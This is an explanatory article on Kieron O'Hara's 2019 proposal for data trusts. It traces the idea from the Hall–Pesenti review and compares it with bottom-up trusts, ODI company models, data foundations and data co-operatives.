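# Kieron O'Hara on data trusts as a model of data stewardship

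## Why the UK began to discuss data trusts

Kieron O'Hara is a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Southampton who writes about trust, privacy and the World Wide Web. In February 2019 he published a white paper on data trusts, one proposed model of data stewardship. Data stewardship means looking after data and deciding who may use it, for what purpose and on what terms. People who use the term "data trust" agree that it governs the sharing of data, but they disagree about most other things, including whether it has anything to do with the trusts that lawyers set up to hold money and land.

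In *Data Trusts*, O'Hara (2019) responded to a 2017 review of the British AI industry by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti. They had recommended data trusts as a way of getting data to AI developers but had left the structure open. O'Hara therefore asked which existing structures a data trust could use, and how data trusts relate to trusts in the legal sense. He argued that a data trust should work within existing law and add ethical, technical and governance support for trustworthy data processing.

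O'Hara was then an associate professor in Electronics and Computer Science at the University of Southampton. The university's *Committees* page (2019) for a workshop on data trusts also lists him as a director of its Web Science Institute, responsible for policy. He had worked for government on the release of public data. He wrote the Cabinet Office's 2011 report on transparency, open data and privacy, and from 2011 to 2015 he chaired a panel on opening up crime and criminal justice data. He also helped to lead UKAN, a network of professionals who anonymise data. The university's profile *Kieron O'Hara* lists his books, including *Trust: From Socrates to Spin* (2004) and *A Framework for Web Science* (2006), which he wrote with the Web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee and others.

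### Why organisations keep data to themselves

Machine-learning systems learn from large numbers of examples, which are often held by organisations that collected them for another purpose, such as treating patients or billing customers. A developer who can combine several datasets may find patterns that no single holder could find in its own. Holders can publish their data openly or share them under a commercial agreement, but neither suits every case, and some holders may have reasons not to share at all. Gefion Thuermer, a Southampton researcher who studied data sharing, described data trusts in a 2019 paper as a mechanism for cases where open publication and commercial agreements are not appropriate.

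Some of these reasons are legal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, regulates the "processing" of such data, which includes disclosing the data to someone else, as Lau, Penner and Wong (2019) point out in *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts*. A hospital that passes records to a developer must therefore justify the transfer itself, whatever the developer does afterwards. Intellectual property and duties of confidence raise similar problems for data that are not about people.

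Other reasons are commercial. A firm may fear that a rival will work out its costs or customers from a shared dataset. It may also suspect that other members of a data pool will free-ride, taking data out and putting nothing in. Poor data can embarrass whoever releases them. Economists treat several of these obstacles as market failures, meaning that data go unshared even where sharing would leave everyone better off. London Economics' *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute's work on data trusts* (2019) framed the case for government support partly in those terms.

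A dispute in 2016 illustrated the risk to reputation. The Royal Free hospital in London had shared the records of up to 1.6 million patients with Google DeepMind, the AI company. Both organisations said they were using the records for patients' direct care, and the hospital relied on implied consent, which did not require it to tell patients about the deal. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence thought this unacceptable, and wrote in the Guardian article *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears* (2016) that patients had no direct voice in the arrangement. Lawrence objected that nobody in the deal clearly acted for the patients, but did not oppose the medical research. Any hospital considering a similar partnership could expect the same objection.

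### The Hall–Pesenti review

Hall and Pesenti's review, *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, which the government published on 15 October 2017, made 18 recommendations on data, skills, research and the uptake of AI. The first was that government and industry should run a programme to develop data trusts, so that exchanges of data would be secure and would benefit both sides. The UK Government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) describes these trusts as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements". The next two recommendations, also about the supply of data, were that publicly funded researchers should publish their underlying data in machine-readable form and that the right to read published research should normally include the right to mine it.

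Hall and Pesenti thought much of the difficulty came from holders and users of data having to negotiate terms afresh for each project. They proposed a stock of terms and mechanisms from which the parties could form a data trust for their own purpose. Out-Law's *Review calls for 'data trusts' to help grow artificial intelligence* reproduced the definition of a data trust as "not a legal entity or institution" but "a set of relationships underpinned by a repeatable framework". The framework would comply with the parties' existing obligations and let them share data in a "fair, safe and equitable way".

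With a tested template, two organisations need less time and fewer lawyers to reach an agreement. A repeatable framework does less to address the other reasons for refusing to share data. It cannot assure a hospital that a developer will keep to the terms, or stop a competitor from learning too much. Those problems require somebody to check what the parties do and have the power to stop them, but Hall and Pesenti said little about this role in their definition. They mentioned a "trustee" who would help to manage the data trust, but did not settle to whom the trustee would answer, whether the trustee had to be independent of the organisations sharing data, or what legal form the trust would take. Their recommendation also covered only the organisations that hold data and those that want them for AI. It gave no role to data subjects, the people whom personal data are about.

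O'Hara was well placed to fill these gaps, and he was connected to the review through Hall. She was Regius Professor of Computer Science at Southampton and executive director of the Web Science Institute, where O'Hara held the policy brief and which issued *Data Trusts* as its first white paper. Hall, Madaan and O'Hara co-wrote a chapter on the Web Observatory, a Southampton design for gathering and sharing data about the Web, and Hall and O'Hara later published a book on internet governance, *Four Internets* (2021). The white paper is best read as a sympathetic colleague's attempt to make the recommendation workable, whereas an independent assessor might have asked whether the country needed data trusts at all.

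### The legal trust and the trouble with the word

A legal trust separates owning something from benefiting from it. Suppose a grandmother transfers £50,000 to a solicitor to pay for her grandson's education. The grandmother is the settlor (writers on data often say "trustor"), the solicitor is the trustee and the grandson is the beneficiary. The solicitor now legally owns the money, but must use it for the grandson. If the solicitor spends it on a car, the grandson can go to court. The solicitor owes the grandson a fiduciary duty, a legally enforceable duty of loyalty to the person one acts for.

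Trustees can take proper payment for their work, as Lau and colleagues explain, but the law forbids unauthorised or secret profit, such as a bribe. A trustee can also be a beneficiary, as long as the same person is not both the only trustee and the only beneficiary. This flexibility matters for data because organisations that contribute data usually want something back.

Unlike a company, a legal trust has no legal personality of its own. It consists of the duties that the trustee owes in respect of the property. Hall and Pesenti described a data trust as a set of relationships and denied that it was a legal entity, which fitted a legal trust rather well. They also used the words "trustee" and "equitable", the second of which recalls equity, the body of rules in English law from which trusts grew. Lau and colleagues called the definition "somewhat coy" because it sounded like the trust that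 a Chancery lawyer would recognise, yet Hall and Pesenti never said that they meant one.

If a hospital and an AI company share patient records under a standard contract, each looks after its own interests, and the patients, who did not sign, have only the rights that data protection law already gives them. If a trustee is in charge, with the patients as beneficiaries, the trustee must turn down a deal that suits the hospital and the company but harms the patients, and the patients can sue a trustee who accepts it. Someone who takes "data trust" to mean the second arrangement will expect a protection that Hall and Pesenti did not promise.

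Readers immediately began to supply details that the report had left out. On 16 October 2017, a day after its publication, Artificial Lawyer's *UK Gov-Backed Report Calls for AI Data Trusts; Praises Legal Sector* (2017) described data trusts to an audience of lawyers as "legally binding, long term, framework arrangements". The everyday meaning of "trust" added to the confusion. Trust is an attitude towards a person or organisation, whereas trustworthiness is a property of that person or organisation, so calling an arrangement a "trust" does not mean that anyone has confidence in it. The Royal Free is also an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, and this further use of the word could make the argument harder for patients to follow.

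### From Edwards's proposal to the first pilots

The comparison between data and legal trusts is older than the review. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards (2003) sketched it in a short conference paper on privacy in online shopping. In a fuller article in 2004, Edwards likened the consumer and the data collector to the parties to a common-law trust, and proposed a "privacy tax" on the profits of firms that collect and process data. The tax would pay for compensation and better enforcement. In 2016 Lawrence proposed that data subjects pool their data in a mutual organisation, which would set the conditions for sharing and owe its members a duty of care. In the blog post *Data trusts* (2016), Lawrence traced the idea to conversations with the barrister Jonathan Price in early 2015.

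It is uncertain who coined the term "data trust". Lau and colleagues date it to about 2016 and cite Lawrence, while Porcaro (2021) credits Edwards's 2004 article. The abstract of that article contains the comparison with a trust but not the phrase "data trust", so the disagreement may be more about the label than the idea. Edwards and Lawrence were both concerned with the weak position of the individual. Hall and Pesenti adopted similar terms in 2017 for a different problem, the shortage of data for AI companies.

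By 2018 people were using "data trust" in several senses. Jack Hardinges identified five in *What is a data trust?*, an essay for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British organisation that promotes wider and more trustworthy access to data. Some people meant a repeatable framework of terms, much as Hall and Pesenti did, and some meant a mutual organisation, as Lawrence did. Others meant a legal structure, a store of data, or public oversight of access to data. In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a "Civic Data Trust" to approve and control data collection in a new smart-city district, where asking every passer-by for consent was unrealistic. Lau and colleagues read the Toronto plan as mainly preventive, whereas British policy aimed to increase data sharing.

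The ODI thought that so many definitions would lead people to misunderstand each other, so in October 2018 it defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". The ODI's *Defining a data trust* explains that the trustors, who may be individuals or organisations that hold data, give trustees some of their rights to control it. The trustees decide who gets access and for what purposes, and have a legally binding duty to decide in the beneficiaries' best interests. Such a trust also needs a clear purpose, a defined way of making decisions, a description of how it shares the benefits, and sustainable funding.

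The ODI's definition went well beyond Hall and Pesenti's review, which had described relationships between the parties to an exchange. The ODI put an independent decision-maker between those parties. Its choice of beneficiaries is more awkward, because they include the researchers and developers who receive the data as well as the people who gain from what those developers make. A trustee who owes loyalty to both an app developer and the public will sometimes have to choose between them, and the definition includes no rule for doing so.

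The wording also left out the duty of loyalty. Hardinges acknowledged the omission in a 2020 post, when the ODI changed its definition to "independent, fiduciary stewardship of data". He also explained that the ODI did not insist on trust law, because its legal advisers believed that other legal forms could impose independence and fiduciary duties just as well. The ODI had therefore borrowed the roles of a legal trust without committing itself to using one, and a reader of its definition could still be unsure whether a data trust was a legal trust.

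Practical work began before anyone had resolved this. The government had committed to exploring data trusts as part of its AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry, and in 2018 the ODI joined the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the funding agency Innovate UK to test the idea. According to the ODI (2019), three pilots ran from December 2018 to 31 March 2019. The Office for AI funded two, one on the illegal wildlife trade and one on food waste. Innovate UK funded the third, which looked at public services in Greenwich, including data on parking spaces and charging points for electric cars.

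O'Hara was working on the question over the same months. At a Southampton workshop with Tsinghua University on 27 November 2018, opened by Hall, he asked the audience what a data trust is and what it means for the future (Web Science Institute, *WSI Workshop with Tsinghua*, 2019). He published *Data Trusts* on 13 February 2019, while the pilots were still running, so he made his case without their results. The ODI presented those results in London on 15 April 2019, reporting strong interest in data trusts but no single way to build one. That September, *Decision making processes for data sharing* (Walker, Simperl et al., 2019), a conference paper O'Hara co-wrote, still found "as yet no agreed definition of a data trust".

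## O'Hara's 2019 proposal: trustworthy processing within the law

O'Hara begins his argument in *Data Trusts* with the point that a data trust must respect existing law, so it cannot make an illegal use of data legal. For example, a developer with no lawful ground for obtaining a hospital's records does not gain one by joining a data trust.

However, keeping to the law is often not enough to persuade people to share data. A hospital may be legally free to release records but still refuse because it fears for its reputation. O'Hara therefore wants a data trust to hold anyone who seeks data through it to the constraints of trustworthiness as well as those of law. In return, he expects data processors seen as trustworthy to get better access to data. (In the GDPR, a "processor" handles data on another's instructions, but O'Hara's argument applies to anyone who receives and uses data.) For this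 reason, he calls data trusts both constraining and liberating. A developer gives up some lawful uses of data but gains access to datasets that their holders would otherwise have kept to themselves.

Few people would dispute that a data trust must obey the law, and requiring more than the law does is a design choice. The claim that good conduct will bring in more data is a prediction, and the value of data trusts to the AI industry depends on whether it is right. *The new ecosystem of trust*, a paper from the British innovation foundation Nesta that took its broad definition of data trusts from O'Hara, cites some evidence for it. In a 2018 poll, 73 per cent of people said they would share personal data to improve public services if there were a simple and secure way to do it. But people often don't do what they say they would, and a poll about public services is weak evidence about what a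 hospital or a manufacturer would release to an AI company.

### Who has to trust whom

O'Hara observed that most earlier work on data trusts had concentrated on winning the trust of data subjects. He extended the problem of trust to everyone involved in AI, including the organisations that provide data and those that use it.

Each of these parties depends on the others for something it cannot easily check. A data provider cannot see what a developer does with a copy of its records. The developer does not know how the provider collected the records, and may have to withdraw a product if the provider labelled them badly or had no right to share them. The data subject depends on both but usually deals with only one. A data trust that reassures patients may therefore still fail if the hospital doubts the developer or the developer doubts the records.

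O'Hara also pointed out that datasets without personal data can raise problems of trust. Temperature logs from a food company's refrigerated lorries contain nothing about customers, but a competitor could use them to work out how much the company ships and how often its equipment fails. The GDPR does not apply to such logs, and the law protects the company less than it protects a patient, so the data trust's own rules have to provide more of the protection.

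### Trust and trustworthiness

The white paper covers four areas, of which trust and trustworthiness come first. O'Hara had worked out the difference between them in a 2012 book chapter, *Trust from the Enlightenment to the Digital Enlightenment*. A trustworthy agent, on his definition, is one who does what she says she will do, other things being equal. He writes this as a relation between four things:

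Tw⟨Y, Z, R, C⟩

Y is the agent, R is a claim about how Y will behave, Z is whoever makes the claim, and C is the set of contexts in which the claim applies. Suppose a data trust (Z) announces that an AI company (Y) will use hospital scans only for research (R) during a particular project (C). The company is trustworthy in this respect if it behaves as the data trust said it would. Z must also have the authority to speak for Y, because a stranger's promise does not bind the company.

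Trust is somebody else's attitude towards Y's trustworthiness, and it has more parts:

Tr⟨X, Y, Z, I(R, c), Deg, Warr⟩

X is the one who trusts, in this case the hospital. I(R, c) is X's own interpretation of the claim in the contexts that X cares about, Deg is X's degree of confidence, and Warr is the grounds for that confidence. The hospital may take "research" to mean academic research, while the company takes it to include product development. The company can then keep its promise as the company understands it and still lose the hospital's trust.

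O'Hara concluded that the aim should be for X to trust Y when, and only when, Y is trustworthy, rather than to increase trust as such. This is hard to arrange because each benefits from something the other controls, X from Y's trustworthiness and Y from X's trust. O'Hara illustrated the difficulty with a one-off game in which X can invest €3 with Y. If all goes well, each makes €10, but Y must spend €1 on arrangements that allow her to keep her word.

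| | Y is trustworthy | Y is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| X trusts Y | X gains €10, Y gains €9 | X loses €3, Y gains €3 |
| X distrusts Y | X gains nothing, Y loses €1 | Neither gains or loses |

A cautious X keeps his €3 and a cautious Y saves her €1, so both miss the large profit. On average, X does better by trusting if the chance that Y is trustworthy is above 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent. Y does better by being trustworthy if the chance that X will trust her is above 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent. Neither needs much confidence in the other, and an institution that vouched for both might give them enough.

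Cheating earns Y only €3 in this game, but in many exchanges of data the gain is larger. If a copied dataset were worth €15 to a dishonest developer, she would do better by cheating whenever X trusted her. Reassurance would no longer help, and someone would have to be able to punish her.

O'Hara's chapter allows for both situations. Y can signal trustworthiness, for example through a good record or a commitment that Y would be worse off for breaking. An institution can also provide credentials for Y, or give X a sanction to use if Y cheats. O'Hara thought regulation necessary but insufficient, because firms with no other restraint would look for ways around the rules, or break them when they were sure nobody would find out. A data trust could provide some of that restraint by checking users before they receive data and excluding those who misuse it.

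### Ethics

If trustworthiness means doing what one says, a company can achieve it by promising very little. O'Hara had noticed this in American regulation, where the Federal Trade Commission checked whether a company had followed its own privacy policy, but not whether the policy protected anyone's privacy. A data trust needs a standard for judging the promises themselves, which is a good reason to treat ethics separately, as the white paper does.

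His 2012 chapter suggests what the standard might be. He took from Immanuel Kant the principle that a trustworthy system should serve its users and not treat them as a resource. He did not object to a company making money from people's data, provided that its main purpose was to give those people a good service. He also drew on David Hume to argue that designers should understand sympathetically the situations in which people will rely on a system, instead of excluding awkward ones in the small print. He cited the philosopher Annette Baier, who warned that a morality modelled on contracts overlooks people who depend on someone much more powerful. Patients are in this position when a hospital and a company agree terms for the use of their records.

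A hypothetical example shows how such standards could rule out a lawful use. Two hospitals, a university and a software company set up a data trust for joint research on asthma, and tell patients that they will use the pooled records to improve treatment. The university produces anonymous counts of asthma attacks in each neighbourhood. The company then asks to use the counts in a product that helps insurers set premiums. In this example, nobody could identify a patient from the counts, so the GDPR does not apply, and no contract, duty of confidence or insurance rule forbids the plan.

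The trustees would still have good reason to refuse. Setting insurance premiums is not treatment, and patients who heard about it could fairly complain that the partners had misled them. Residents of neighbourhoods with high counts, including people whose records were never in the pool, might also pay more for insurance.

The trustees could also offer narrower access. Walker and colleagues, in the short paper O'Hara co-wrote, advise them to consider who is eligible to use the data, how to measure the benefit, when access should end, and how to preserve the original purpose and reduce the movement of data. In the asthma project, the trustees might let the company use the counts for twelve months to help health services decide where to open clinics. The company would run its analysis on the university's servers and publish a description of the results. It would lose a product it could lawfully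 have sold, but the hospitals would have more reason to contribute next year's records because they had seen the trustees refuse that use.

Trustees who refused every request that might upset someone would never betray a patient, but they would release no data and so lose the benefits of sharing it. Walker and colleagues therefore ask trustees to examine those benefits as rigorously as the risks.

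### Architecture

Architecture here means the technical arrangements that determine where the data are stored, how a researcher finds them, who can open them and what the system records about their use. These arrangements matter to trustworthiness because a promise is easier to believe when the system makes it difficult to break. If the software company in the asthma project never receives a copy of the counts, the hospitals do not have to rely on its promise to delete them.

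O'Hara looked for existing systems that a data trust could use, and the white paper's keywords include the Web Observatory, the Southampton platform for sharing datasets. The platform was still at an early stage, and Brown (2017) studied it as a proposal in *The DNA of Web Observatories*, a Southampton doctoral thesis. It is relevant because a platform for datasets from many sources, like a data trust, has to help researchers find data without giving everyone permission to use them.

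Four months after the white paper, Alsaad, O'Hara and Carr (2019), in *Institutional repositories as a data trust infrastructure*, proposed institutional repositories as another possible technology for data trusts in research projects with several partners. An institutional repository is the online archive in which a university keeps its researchers' papers and data. Repositories are attractive because universities already fund and staff them, and because they can show a catalogue entry to everyone while limiting who may open the file. But universities built them mainly to make research public. A data trust also needs someone to judge each request and to check afterwards what the recipient did, and the software cannot do either.

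Technical security also does not address some worries. O'Hara's 2012 chapter quotes the privacy scholar Charles Raab's remark that encryption is no comfort to a person if a lender then uses inaccurate data about her. O'Hara thought it an enormous mistake for designers to define trustworthiness by the technical specification alone, because most users judge a system by how it affects them.

### Legal status

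O'Hara's data trust works within existing law, so it can be set up without Parliament creating a new kind of body. His thesis describes what a data trust should do without prescribing a legal form, and several forms might be suitable.

O'Hara did use the vocabulary of trust law. Walker and colleagues, citing the white paper, describe trustees who act for both beneficiaries and trustors. In an ordinary legal trust, the trustor, or settlor, normally has no further say after handing over the property, but a hospital that contributes records will usually want one. The Open Data Institute denies outright that data trusts are legal trusts, though other writers dispute this.

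Who can enforce the extra constraints depends on the form chosen. If the constraints appear only in a contract between the partners in the asthma project, patients generally cannot sue over a breach. Under O'Hara's thesis, processors must be trustworthy towards everyone concerned, but an arrangement that meets this requirement on paper may still leave data subjects without a remedy.

### Being trusted without being trustworthy

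The weakest step in O'Hara's argument is the last, which makes access to data depend on whether others perceive a processor as trustworthy. They can be wrong, so a dishonest company with a good reputation may obtain data that an honest but unknown start-up is refused. If looking trustworthy is easier than being trustworthy, the prospect of better access encourages companies to work on their appearance.

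The name "data trust" could contribute to the problem. The PHG Foundation notes in *Are data trusts trustworthy?* that terms such as "data trust" and "trusted research environment" imply that an arrangement deserves trust, whatever its features. In O'Hara's terms, a hospital that relied on the label would have poor grounds for its confidence, even if it turned out to be justified.

O'Hara had anticipated much of this objection in 2012. He acknowledged that an untrustworthy person can counterfeit any explicit signal, and he wanted signals that are an unavoidable by-product of doing the job well. A log that the system keeps automatically is better evidence than a certificate on a website. He also relied on institutions that make deception unprofitable. This reply is sound but incomplete, because the hospital now has to decide whether the data trust checks its users properly, and it could be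 wrong about that as well. Outside audits and a public record of the requests that trustees had refused would help.

The incentive O'Hara describes operates through the perceptions of whoever controls the data. In the asthma project, the hospitals decide whether to release records, so the company gets access if it convinces them, even if patients would object. The Royal Free trusted DeepMind enough to share its records, and the public controversy came later. O'Hara's wider view of trust, however, gives a reason to consult patients.

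Some companies can also obtain data without being trusted. O'Hara predicted in 2012 that a social network that existed mainly to harvest data would inevitably lose trust. But a dominant platform may still collect data after losing trust because, as Nesta points out, people may have few realistic alternatives. A company that depends on voluntary sharing, such as a start-up that needs hospital records, therefore has more to gain from being trustworthy than one that already collects the data it wants.

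### From the thesis to data protection by design

Some of O'Hara's Southampton colleagues turned his thesis into a procedure. In *Data protection by design* (2020), Stalla-Bourdillon, Thuermer and colleagues adopted his idea that data trusts support trustworthy processing through constraints that go beyond the law. They reasoned that one must establish what the law requires before adding to it, so they began with Article 25 of the GDPR, which obliges whoever controls personal data to build protection into the processing through technical and organisational measures. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

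Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues derived eight steps from the GDPR's data protection principles. An organisation that wants to share data defines its purpose and identifies a legal basis. It reduces the data to what the purpose requires, decides how long to keep them, checks that they are accurate and verifies that the processing is fair. It then decides who may have access, and monitors what happens so that it can demonstrate compliance later. In a data trust, members would prepare their datasets in this way and let authorised users search descriptions of them without seeing the data. The data trust would assess the risks of each proposed use and repeat the assessment whenever somebody suggested a new purpose. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues thought that this process contributed more to trustworthiness than the choice of legal form.

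All eight steps come from the GDPR, so an organisation that completes them has done roughly what the law already requires. The steps also concern personal data, so they would not help the food company with its temperature logs. Data Pitch, an EU-funded programme that ran from 2017 to 2019 and on which Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues had worked, did impose constraints of the kind O'Hara had in mind. It matched companies and public bodies that held data with start-ups and other small firms that wanted to use them. The firms had to sign an ethics statement as well as a contract. Both sides described the data they planned to share or use, and the organisers suggested ways to reduce the risks.

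Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues did not measure whether data providers shared more because of these safeguards, so Data Pitch does not test O'Hara's prediction about access. It does show how much still depended on the recipients' good conduct. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues advise against moving data unnecessarily, but in most Data Pitch projects the provider sent the data to the small firm's own systems or to a commercial cloud service that the firm paid for.

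## How O'Hara's model differs from other forms of data stewardship

O'Hara described how a data trust should behave but left its legal form open, so two data trusts could both meet his standards while being accountable to different people. Other writers were more definite about whom a steward should serve, or about which legal form would ensure that it acted honestly. In *Data trusts*, published in the European Data Protection Law Review in November 2020, O'Hara critically reviewed three concepts of data trust. He treated data trusts as institutions for managing data so that people can share it ethically. Hall and Pesenti had denied that a data trust was an institution, but the word suits most of the models that others had proposed by the time of O'Hara's article.

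### Bottom-up data trusts

In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), Lawrence and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix developed his earlier idea of a mutual organisation into a proposal that relied on trust law. They were concerned that people reveal themselves gradually, through purchases, messages and searches. Each item matters little, but a company that combines them may learn things that a person would not tell her friends. She can challenge an important decision, such as the refusal of a mortgage, but not the many small ones that together shape what companies show and offer her. Few people try to find out what data companies hold about them. The article cites a study in which some large organisations reported that nobody had asked them for access to personal data, although people had had that right for more than fifteen years.

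Delacroix and Lawrence propose that people pool their GDPR rights in a legal trust. The data subjects are usually both the settlors and the beneficiaries, and an independent trustee exercises the rights for them. For example, 200,000 customers of a supermarket could put the rights over their loyalty-card records into a trust whose terms allow research on diet but forbid sales to insurers. The trustee could have the supermarket send the records to medical researchers, who otherwise depend on people's inaccurate reports of what they eat. If the supermarket began to deal with insurers, the trustee could demand that it erase the records. The supermarket might change its policy to avoid losing so many records, though it could ignore the loss of a single customer's.

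People would choose among many such trusts and could switch between them. One trust might give data freely to medical research, while another sought the highest price or shared as little as possible. Delacroix and Lawrence think this would suit people's different attitudes to risk better than a single set of rules. People would only have a real choice if new trusts were easy to set up and kept data secure, and if people could have their data moved or erased.

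The trustee of a bottom-up data trust would owe its members undivided loyalty. This is stricter than an ordinary duty of care, which requires only reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In a dispute, the trustee would have to prove that she had acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject proposals to impose fiduciary duties on the companies that collect data, such as the American legal scholar Jack Balkin's "information fiduciaries". They compare such a company to a doctor who owns shares in the firm whose drugs she prescribes. O'Hara was less strict and accepted that a company could make money from people's data if its main purpose was to serve them. In a bottom-up trust, that company could receive data but could not be the steward.

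A trustee's bargaining power would vary with the kind of data. The GDPR right to move data to another organisation covers only data that the person provided and that the company processes with their consent or under a contract. This right does not apply to a credit reference agency that relies on another legal basis, "legitimate interests". The agency can often refuse to erase data too. Delacroix and Lawrence concede that a trustee could do little more here than demand information and press for better terms. O'Hara (2022), in *Privacy, privacy-enhancing technologies & the individual*, later described data trusts of this kind as a novel application of trust law.

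### Stewardship through a contract or a company

The Open Data Institute (ODI) started from the case of organisations that hold data but hesitate to release them. In *Data trusts in 2020*, Hardinges expected independent stewards to slow some sharing, much as O'Hara expected data trusts to add constraints. Out-Law reported in 2019 that the ODI proposed keeping the steward independent by having data holders and users either stay out of decisions about access or take part without dominating them.

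The ODI took legal advice from Queen Mary University of London and the law firms BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons. In their 2019 report, *Data trusts*, the advisers concluded that trust law was unsuitable. Emily Barwell of BPE set out the alternatives in *Introducing Data Trusts* (2019), an article for the Society for Computers and Law. The parties can sign a contract, but this becomes awkward when members come and go, and it does not in itself create an independent steward. Barwell thought a company more flexible. Its directors act as stewards, and the organisations that share data can become its members. However, the directors also owe duties to the company that may conflict with the purpose of the data trust.

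In the asthma project from the previous section, the two hospitals and the university might set up a company with a written purpose and rules. The company would sign one agreement with each hospital about supplying records and another with each developer about using them. Pinsent Masons recommends standard versions of both in its guide, *Data trusts*. The practical case for this model is that lawyers know how to draft the documents, and nobody has to wait for a judge or Parliament to decide whether the arrangement is valid. Hardinges also pointed out that the National Trust, which looks after countryside and historic houses for the public, began in 1894 as a not-for-profit company.

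### Data foundations and data co-operatives

Stalla-Bourdillon, Wintour and Carmichael, who worked with O'Hara's ideas at Southampton, proposed a third legal form, the foundation, which is an incorporated body with a stated purpose and no shareholders. Under Jersey and Guernsey law, a council runs the foundation and a guardian checks that the council does its job. In a data foundation, the guardian is the independent data steward. The foundation can set up its technical systems and rules before it receives any data, and members can join later through a change to the charter.

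They preferred this to a legal trust for several reasons. A hospital that puts property into an ordinary trust loses its say over what happens to it. A trust has no legal personality, so the trustee is personally liable when something goes wrong. Outsiders may find it hard to see what a trust is doing, and a partner from a civil-law country such as France or Germany may not be familiar with trusts.

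The first objection is the easiest to answer. As IFC Review's *Data trusts in Guernsey* explains, a trustee's duty is to the beneficiaries and not to the settlor, but an organisation that supplies data can be made a beneficiary too. The trust's terms can also require the trustee to consult settlors. The objections about liability and opacity are harder to answer, and a regulated body with its own legal personality has an advantage on both. But a foundation can give data subjects less protection than a trust would. Under Jersey law, those who run a foundation owe its beneficiaries no fiduciary duty, so patients would depend heavily on the guardian.

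According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), the members of a data co-operative pool their data voluntarily, have an equal stake in the organisation and manage it themselves. They therefore need no outside steward. This arrangement is attractive because the people who bear the risks also make the decisions. Data co-operatives already existed in 2021, whereas data trusts under trust law still needed testing.

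Self-government takes time, though, and Delacroix and Lawrence doubt that most people have enough time or knowledge to supervise their data. A majority can also override a minority. If 2,600 asthma patients in a co-operative vote to sell records to a drug company and 2,400 vote against, the minority may have to accept the sale or leave. A trustee would have to consider the interests of all 5,000. The two models can overlap, because a trust's terms may require the trustee to deliberate with the members before each important decision.

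| Model | Whom the steward serves | Legal form | Source of independence | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hara's data trust (2019) | Everyone with a stake in the data | Left open | Depends on the form and rules chosen | Trustworthy processing, which should lead to better access |
| Bottom-up data trust | Data subjects | Legal trust | Undivided loyalty, which a court can enforce | More power for data subjects |
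| ODI's data trust | A defined group of beneficiaries, who may include data users | Usually a contract or company | Limits on the influence of data holders and users | Wider access with less harm |
| Data foundation | The purposes in its charter | Jersey or Guernsey foundation | A guardian | Trustworthy sharing between organisations |
| Data co-operative | Its members | Co-operative | Members' control, without an outside steward | The members' common goals |

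### Wider access or more power for data subjects

O'Hara and the ODI hoped that good stewardship would persuade organisations to release more data. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted to give data subjects a voice, and saw wider access as a possible benefit. These aims are often compatible. A patient who knows that a loyal trustee is in charge may be more willing to contribute to research, and researchers could approach one trustee instead of thousands of patients.

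The aim of widening access to data conflicts with the aim of giving data subjects power when people would prefer to share less. Governments and companies tend to treat a lack of sharing as the problem, but many people think organisations already share too much about them. Ministers may decide that a use of health records is in the public interest when a particular patient would rather not take part. A data trust that turns down most requests is failing if it is meant to widen access, even though it may be using its members' power exactly as they want.

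An honest company might ask the asthma project for access to records on a secure server, for lawful research that would benefit patients and harm nobody. Suppose most of the patients dislike any company using their records, though they have no particular complaint about this one. O'Hara's trustees should listen to them, but would have good grounds to grant access because the company is trustworthy and the research is useful. The trustee of a bottom-up data trust whose terms excluded companies would have to refuse. O'Hara's standards protect patients from being misled or exploited, but don't let them decide who uses their records.

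Delacroix and Lawrence do not make this power absolute. They accept that the law might require every trust to share some kinds of health data, and believe that society can sometimes oblige people to contribute to a greater good. If a government often required such sharing, the trusts would have less to decide, and their members would have less reason to choose one trust over another.

The two camps also disagreed about what should be called a data trust. *Data trusts*, the note of a workshop that Delacroix and Lawrence helped to organise in Cambridge in September 2019, warns against "trust-washing", or calling systems data trusts when they give the public no meaningful role and do not help people to assert their rights together. Hardinges objected to tying data trusts to one purpose. He thought an organisation holding data could also have good reasons to hand decisions to an independent steward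 with fiduciary duties.

Hardinges is right about data that are not personal. The food company's refrigerator logs have no data subjects, so nobody has GDPR rights over them to pool. The workshop's organisers accepted something similar about a project on the illegal wildlife trade, where agreements between organisations might be enough. An advantage of O'Hara's model is that it covers both personal and non-personal data. For hospital records, however, access is a poor measure of success on its own, because a patient's reluctance then counts only as an obstacle. A data trust for such records needs somebody whose job is to represent the patients, which O'Hara did not require.

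### What a trustee can hold

O'Hara asked in his white paper how data trusts relate to trusts in law, and Delacroix and Lawrence offered their legal analysis partly in reply. In her 2021 foreword to the Ada Lovelace Institute report, Hall wrote that she and Pesenti had used the term "data trust" figuratively, and that others now used it literally for arrangements under trust law. A literal trust requires something for the trustee to hold.

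The ODI's legal advisers thought that data could not be held in trust because they are not property. English judges have been reluctant to treat information as property. In *Boardman v Phipps*, where a trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries had profited from what they learned about a company while acting for the trust, Lord Upjohn said that "information is not property at all". Lau and colleagues agree with him about information, but distinguish it from a right of access to information. If a hospital emails a file to a trustee, the hospital still has its own copy, so no property changes hands. If the hospital signs a contract allowing the trustee to use its database, the trustee gains a right that has economic value and can be held for others.

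The property lawyer Ben McFarlane made a similar argument in Oxford Law Blogs' *Data Trusts and Defining Property*, using the example of a solicitor's client account. The solicitor has no particular banknotes in the bank, only a right to be paid by it, but nobody doubts that the solicitor can hold this right in trust for clients. McFarlane argued that courts ask whether something is property for different reasons. A judge may decide that a stranger who interferes with data is not automatically liable, and still allow a trustee to hold rights over the data.

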